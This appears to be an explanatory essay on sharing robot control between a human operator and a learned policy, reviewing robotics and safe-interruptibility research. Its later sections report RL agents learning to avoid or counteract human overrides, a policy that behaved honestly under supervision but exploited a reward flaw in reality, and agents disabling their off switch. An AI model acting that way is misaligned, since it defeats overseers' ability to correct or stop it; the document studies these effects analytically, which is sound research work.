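In *DexterityGen* (2025), the operator alone controls the robot's arm but shares control of the fingers with a learned controller. The arm follows the operator's wrist, and the controller turns the operator's finger movements into ones less likely to drop the object. In simulation, finger policies disturbed with noise lasted 10 to 100 times longer when the controller corrected them.

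A simpler division lets the person move the hand and automates its grip. *Language Conditioned Multi-Finger Dexterous Manipulation Enabled by Physical Compliance* (2024) uses a controller that maintains the contact force on an object. When operators tried to grasp two 100-gram boxes together, they succeeded 62.5% of the time with the controller and never without it. This is evidence that people benefit from not having to regulate force themselves, but it is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because the help came from force control.

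*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a prosthesis system by Vasile and colleagues in which a camera-based controller keeps turning the wrist towards the object as the user reaches for it. The user decides when to move to the next phase and carries out the final grasp.

Imitation has also been used for whole humanoids. According to *Stiffness Copilot* (2026), Rouxel and colleagues used teleoperated demonstrations to train a policy to place the robot's contacts and stabilise it while a person operates it.

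Legs probably suit reinforcement learning better than fingers do because their performance is easier to score. The legs should stay upright and walk at the commanded speed almost regardless of what the operator does with the arms, but the right finger movement depends on which object the person wants and what they plan to do with it. A designer could still use the humanoid method by having a simulator move the wrist along human-like paths while a policy practises closing the fingers. The policy would also need some signal of when to grasp.

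### Could Sally's arm be trained this way?

For Sally's arm, the designer could have a program turn the wrist at random while the policy practises moving the cup. The policy would observe the tilt and command only the three speeds of the hand. After enough practice, a cup tilted at 60 degrees would be an ordinary state for the policy.

The designer also has to remove the penalty for spilling, at least while a person controls the wrist. Suppose the policy still loses 1 point for each step in which water spills and 0.1 for each step that passes, and the wrist stays tilted for the whole trip. At the usual speed, the trip takes 100 steps and the policy loses 110 points. At double speed, the trip takes 50 steps and the policy loses 55. Since the policy can't level the cup, it would learn to speed along the flower bed whenever somebody tilts the cup.

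This problem mostly doesn't arise with humanoids, because an operator who moves the arms rarely wants the robot to fall over, whereas Sally wants the behavior that her policy's reward penalizes.

However, the designer doesn't have to foresee the flowers, only that somebody may turn the wrist. The designer can then reward the arm for keeping to its path at a steady speed when that happens. With IODA, the designer doesn't even need to know which axis a person will control, so Sally could choose a different one tomorrow. But a retrained policy acts on the real state, so it can still correct its path if something knocks the arm sideways.

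Retraining needn't be expensive for a designer with a good simulator. All four stages of Bora's project took about 14 hours on one laptop graphics card. If every training step took the same time, the stage with fast arm sequences accounted for about two of them. Nor does a policy have to start again from nothing when it needs new inputs, such as the positions of joints it used to ignore. Bora adds them to the network with weights of zero:

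$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

Here $x$ is the old input and $W$ is the first layer's old weights. The enlarged policy initially behaves exactly like the old one, and further training can then adjust the new weights. He used this to add a leg-motion reference, and switching to the enlarged policy changed the actions by no more than 0.00001.

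A single policy might also learn to work with many partitions. The designer could pick a different selection matrix $S$ for each training run, move the person's axes with a program, and give $S$ to the policy as an input:

$$a = Su + (I-S)\,\pi(s,S)$$

The policy would then know which of its outputs count. Sally's four-axis arm has only 14 partitions that give each party at least one axis. A 29-joint humanoid has more than 500 million, although hardly anyone would want some of them, such as one that gives the person a left knee and a right elbow. Each of the humanoid systems above uses a single partition, so they provide no evidence on how well one policy could handle many. Some partitions would be unworkable for any policy, since a robot can't be expected to balance while a person moves one of its legs. Including these in training could take practice time from the useful ones.

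### What the robot gives up

People throw out their arms to regain their balance when they trip, but a robot can't do this while an operator controls its arms. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of AMO. Its arm control doesn't account for whether the robot is losing its balance, so during fast movements only the legs and waist can keep it from falling.

The operator may make a stumble worse. In these training runs, the arm motion doesn't depend on what the legs are doing, so a recording of someone waving continues while the robot trips. A real operator who sees the camera view lurch may freeze or jerk their own arms back. HOMIE sends its commands over Wi-Fi, so an arm could also stop during an interruption and then jump to catch up. The smoothed motions used in training don't include such jumps, though the robot's software could limit arm speed.

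In principle, a policy that controls the whole body can do everything a divided one can and also use the arms to balance. The comparisons here show little of this advantage so far. In FALCON's test with weights, the whole-body policy followed both the arm targets and the walking speed less accurately than the pair of policies did. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single policy has to explore a much larger set of actions while it learns two loosely related skills. But these results come from teams that built divided controllers, and a more thoroughly trained whole-body policy might do better.

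Part of the lost coordination can be recovered if the person's input sets a target for the policy instead of controlling an axis directly. In AMO, when the operator reaches for something low, the system works out how far the torso should lean and passes that to the policy, which controls the waist motors and also uses the legs. The robot can then bend forward by about 90 degrees, compared with only 30 when Li and colleagues commanded the waist angles directly.

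## What happens if the policy keeps learning while a person holds some axes?

So far, Sally's policy has stayed the same however often she watered her flowers. But if the robot stores these shared runs and trains on them, her pouring affects how the arm moves later, even when she only wants tea. The effect depends on whether the log stores the action the policy proposed or the one the robot executed, and on whether the reward is still the one for the old task.

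### A pour in the training data

Suppose the reward still subtracts 1 point for each step in which water spills and 0.1 for every step. The arm can reach its goal along the flower bed in 100 steps or around it in 200. Sally pours for 60 steps whenever the cup passes over the bed, and otherwise leaves the wrist level.

| Route | Sally doesn't pour | Sally pours over the bed |
|---|---|---|
| Along the bed | −10 | −70 |
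| Around the bed | −20 | −20 |

If training reinforces whatever scores best in the shared runs, the arm learns to go around the flowers. An arm with spare joints could score even better by taking the short route and turning another joint to counter Sally's wrist movement, which would keep the cup level and lose only 10 points for the trip. In both cases, Sally can no longer water anything.

The algorithm learns from logged records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so it matters which action is logged. In the earlier watering example, Sally's roll replaced the policy's zero and tilted the cup. A log of executed actions correctly links the tilt to a roll of the wrist, while a log of proposed actions links it to a command not to roll the wrist. After enough runs with proposed actions logged, the policy learns that cups tip over near the flower bed whatever it does with the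 wrist, which is true only while Sally controls the roll.

### Learning without avoiding the person

The same problem arises when a person interrupts the whole robot. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to favor the outdoor work.

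*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change the value of what it eventually learns. If the interruptions stopped, the agent would do its original task as well as possible.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it looks ahead. Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate towards

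$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The maximum assumes that the robot will take the best action next, even if a person is about to override it. In Sally's case, the best action over the flower bed keeps the wrist level, so Q-learning still rates the short route at −10 (ignoring discounting) and keeps using it.

Another algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the robot executes next. The action executed over the flower bed includes Sally's roll, so Sarsa rates the short route at −70 and the robot goes around. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible if it uses the value of a next action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

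Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this from interruptions to any change between the policy's output and the robot's motion. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the usual model:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

This is the probability that the robot executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. With no interference, it equals the policy's probability of choosing $a$. If Sally's command $u(s)$ depends only on the state, partitioned control is the case where the executed action is always $Su(s)+(I-S)\pi(s)$. In a later version of the model, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), the agent, like Sally's policy, observes the state before it chooses but doesn't observe the modification.

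The table lists four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt analyse, assuming that the log contains executed actions. The last column applies their results to Sally's arm.

| Algorithm | How it values an action | Effect in Sally's case |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Assumes the best action follows | Keeps using the short route |
| Virtual Sarsa | Assumes an action from its own policy follows | Keeps using the short route |
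| Empirical Sarsa | Uses the action the robot executes next | Goes around the bed |
| Evolution strategies | Compares the total reward of whole policies | Goes around, or turns another joint against her |

Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not the current one, so it learns to avoid the flower bed but not to counteract Sally's wrist at that moment. Evolution strategies account for both because they try complete policies and keep those that score well, regardless of why.

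A small experiment shows how large this difference can be. An agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, a supervisor aborted its real task, with a 3-point penalty. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw, and received the penalty every time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation instead. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs.

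Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In another test, where the agent could disable its off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone. But they also walked the agent into a bottle of whisky, which earned a small reward and then made many of its later moves random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

Langlois and Everitt suggest logging the action before it is modified to solve the whisky problem. The random moves then become part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to avoid them. If the designer of Sally's arm logs actions this way by accident, Q-learning will learn to avoid Sally's interventions too.

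### What the proofs assume

These guarantees hold for a finite number of states and actions, and they require the robot to keep trying every action in every state. A person who always overrides the robot in the same place can prevent that. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some interruptions at random, and the share it ignores shrinks over time. Under one of their schedules, the robot could still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is roughly 28 hours at ten steps a second.

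Sally wouldn't accept a wrist that failed to follow her commands one time in fourteen. But while she does the pouring, the cup is never level over the flower bed, so the policy has no data to check its estimate for that case. The designer could collect that data from ordinary deliveries along the same route, in which the policy controls the wrist.

Deleting the shared runs can also bias learning, as Orseau and Armstrong warn about removing interrupted runs. For example, if people mostly take control of the wrist when a cup is about to spill, the remaining runs will make a risky route look safe.

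The theory of safe interruptibility also assumes that the designer chose the right reward. The paper mentions interrupting a robot to use it for a task it never learned, which is close to what Sally does. A safely interruptible arm stays good at carrying cups however often she waters the flowers, but it never gets better at helping her water them.

### When the person replaces only some axes

Neither of these papers analyses a division by axes, but the result for Q-learning also applies to one. The Q-learning update doesn't contain $\mathcal{P}_A$, so the result holds whether a person replaces one component of the action or all of them, as long as the log contains the complete executed action and the robot keeps exploring.

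However, ignoring the person hurts performance when the two have to coordinate. In the earlier matching game, suppose the policy has settled on (L, L) and a person now plays R on the first component. If the log records executed actions, the policy learns that (R, L) scores 0 and (R, R) scores 1. But its estimate for (L, L) is still 1 from its own practice, so changing its action would not raise its estimated score. If the log records proposed actions, (L, L) now scores 0 and (L, R) scores 1, so the policy switches its second component to R and matches the person.

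The right record therefore depends on the reward. With Q-learning, the four combinations would work out as follows:

| | Reward for carrying cups | Reward for watering evenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Log holds executed actions** | Carries cups as if Sally would not interfere | Learns to water as if it controlled the wrist |
| **Log holds proposed actions** | Avoids the flowers or works against her | Learns to move the arm to suit her pouring |

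Sally would like the bottom right, and a designer who changes only the log gets the bottom left.

With executed actions in the log, the robot could also take Sally's current command as given and choose the best values for the other axes:

$$a_R=\arg\max_{a'_R}Q\big(s,(u,a'_R)\big)$$

In the game, this immediately gives R. But it accounts for her command only at the current step, because $Q$ still estimates the return with the policy controlling the wrist from the next step on. It also needs a reward for watering, because otherwise the best response to her roll may be to counteract it with another joint.

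SAC, which trained the cup policy, estimates future reward using actions from its current policy, so it should behave much like Virtual Sarsa if the log records the executed actions. But SAC uses neural networks and continuous actions, which these proofs don't cover. PPO, which trains many humanoid policies, learns from runs as they happened, including the overrides, so it would probably adapt to Sally more. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily make policy-search algorithms safely interruptible.

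### Learning from corrections

A person's commands are easier to learn from when they serve the robot's own task. Three systems from 2026 learn from such commands. In each, the operator watches the robot and intervenes when it is about to fail.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, come closest to dividing control by axis. Their robot has two arms and two many-fingered hands, with 56 joints in total, and the operator's authority over the arms and over the hands has separate weights:

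$$a^{\text{exec}}=\big(F_a(a^{\pi}_a,u_a;\beta_a),\;F_h(a^{\pi}_h,u_h;\beta_h)\big)$$

The subscripts $a$ and $h$ stand for arm and hand, $a^\pi$ is the policy's command, $u$ is the operator's, and the two $\beta$s set how much the operator's command counts. For the arms, $F_a$ adds the operator's wrist movement to the policy's motion. For the hands, $F_h$ copies how the operator's fingers have moved since the intervention began, so the robot's fingers don't jump to the operator's pose and drop the object. In a test with a bread clip, the jump was 99.8% smaller than with direct teleoperation.

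The log pairs each observation with the executed action, and the policy then learns to imitate those actions. Policies trained on an hour of such corrections, mixed with the original 20 hours of demonstrations, scored 19% higher on average than policies trained with ordinary teleoperation data. The comparison covered three tasks, with ten test runs per policy on each. Small corrections added to the policy's motion generally worked better than full takeovers. Full authority over the hands and none over the arms would be partitioned control, but Li and colleagues didn't test that setting separately.

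In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) leave the original policy frozen and train a second one to add corrections to its output. The residual assistants described earlier correct a person's command, whereas this one corrects a policy's. When the operator overrides the whole action, the target for the correction is

$$a^{\text{res},*}=a^{\text{human}}-a^{\text{base}}$$

The system also learns from a reward for completing the task. The original policies had learned from 20 demonstrations each, and the additional training took at most 45 minutes per task:

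| Task | Original policy | With learned corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg, easy version | 36% | 100% |
| Inserting a peg, hard version | 28% | 96% |
| Inserting a lid in the right order | 44% | 100% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 100% |

When the system did not learn directly from the operator's actions, it succeeded in only 20% of tests on the easy peg task, even though the operator could still intervene during training.

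Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, work with policies that start from random noise and turn it into an action over several small steps. For a given observation, the noise determines the action. When the operator makes a correction, the method runs the policy's steps backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. If a forward step is $x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta t\,v(x_k,t_k,s)$, where $v$ is the direction the network has learned, the method has to solve

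$$x_k=x_{k+1}-\Delta t\,v(x_k,t_k,s)$$

The unknown $x_k$ appears on both sides, so the method starts with a guess and improves it five times. A small extra network then learns which noise to supply in each state. With a less accurate way of running the steps backwards, success on a simulated assembly task fell to 59%, below the unmodified policy's 64%.

*FlowDAgger* needs no task reward, although it also trains on the policy's own successful runs. On twelve simulated tasks, it raised average success from 53% to 78% with 50 additional runs per task. On real robots, ten runs with corrections raised success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%.

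### What Sally's wrist can teach

In all three systems the operator can correct the motion that went wrong, but Sally can command only the wrist. Suppose the cup is tilted, the policy proposes (0.02, 0, 0, −0.2), and Sally commands a roll of 0.5. The robot executes (0.02, 0, 0, 0.5).

If the policy imitates executed actions, as in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, it learns to roll the wrist at 0.5 and to move at only 2 centimetres a second, although Sally wanted the usual 10. With *Res-HIL*, the target correction is (0, 0, 0, 0.7), so training would treat the slow speed as correct because she didn't change it.

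A designer could prevent this by training only on the axes Sally controls:

$$L=\lVert S(\pi(s)-a^{\text{exec}})\rVert^2$$

The policy would then learn to roll the wrist, but that would help only if Sally later let the robot pour. While she is pouring, the policy needs to improve the arm's speed and path, and her commands contain no examples of those. To teach those, she would have to rate each run, provide a reward for even watering, or occasionally take over the whole arm to demonstrate.

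*FlowDAgger* needs a complete action before it can find the corresponding noise. A designer could instead search for any noise that produces Sally's roll and use the speeds the policy pairs with that roll. If the policy had learned to pour, those speeds might be well coordinated. But a policy that has only carried level cups may have no noise that produces such a roll, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't go far beyond what the original policy can do. The cup policy would also have to generate its actions from noise.

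### Is taking an axis a complaint?

*Res-HIL* also treats an intervention as evidence that something went wrong. It subtracts 0.05 points from the last step before the operator takes over, 0.03 from the step before that, and 0.018 from the one before that. These penalties are small compared with the 10 points for success, but they helped. Without them, the system's success rate on the easy peg task was still 92% after 30 minutes, and it needed frequent interventions.

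If Sally takes the wrist because the arm has brought the cup exactly where she wants it, the same intervention penalty would teach the arm to stop going there. *Res-HIL*'s basic update looks ahead using its own policy's actions, so without the penalty, her interventions might have little effect on what it learns. The penalty brings back the tendency to avoid interruptions that Orseau and Armstrong set out to remove. A designer using partitioned control would have to leave the penalty out, or apply it only when the person marks the intervention as a correction.

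*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the opposite and gives a bonus to the steps in which a person intervenes. In a pilot study with eight people, participants tended to step in when progress stalled, and their corrections were often not very good. The bonus therefore encourages the policy to try such actions, with less emphasis on strict imitation. A separate value estimate keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps, where it could reward the robot for getting stuck.

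This would not penalize Sally's robot arm for reaching the flower bed. But the bonus is supposed to fade as the robot improves and people intervene less, whereas Sally takes control of the wrist every time she waters her flowers.

### Keeping the two tasks apart

Even if the arm learns to water the flowers perfectly, it may pour Sally's tea onto the table unless the policy has an input that distinguishes the two tasks. The policy in *Hand-in-the-Loop* already takes written instructions, so its designer could label the shared runs "water the flowers". The cup policy would need a new input and enough ordinary deliveries in its training to learn the difference.

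Another option is to freeze the original policy and store what the robot learns from Sally in a separate network. Murray and colleagues adapted a policy to a hammering task and tested it on five other tasks it already did well. Average success on those tasks fell from 96% to 88% with their method and to 2% when they retrained the whole policy. Success on one of the five, pushing an object, still fell from 96% to 56% with their method. But they left the extra network on during these tests. Sally could switch it off before asking for tea, and the arm would carry cups exactly as it did before.
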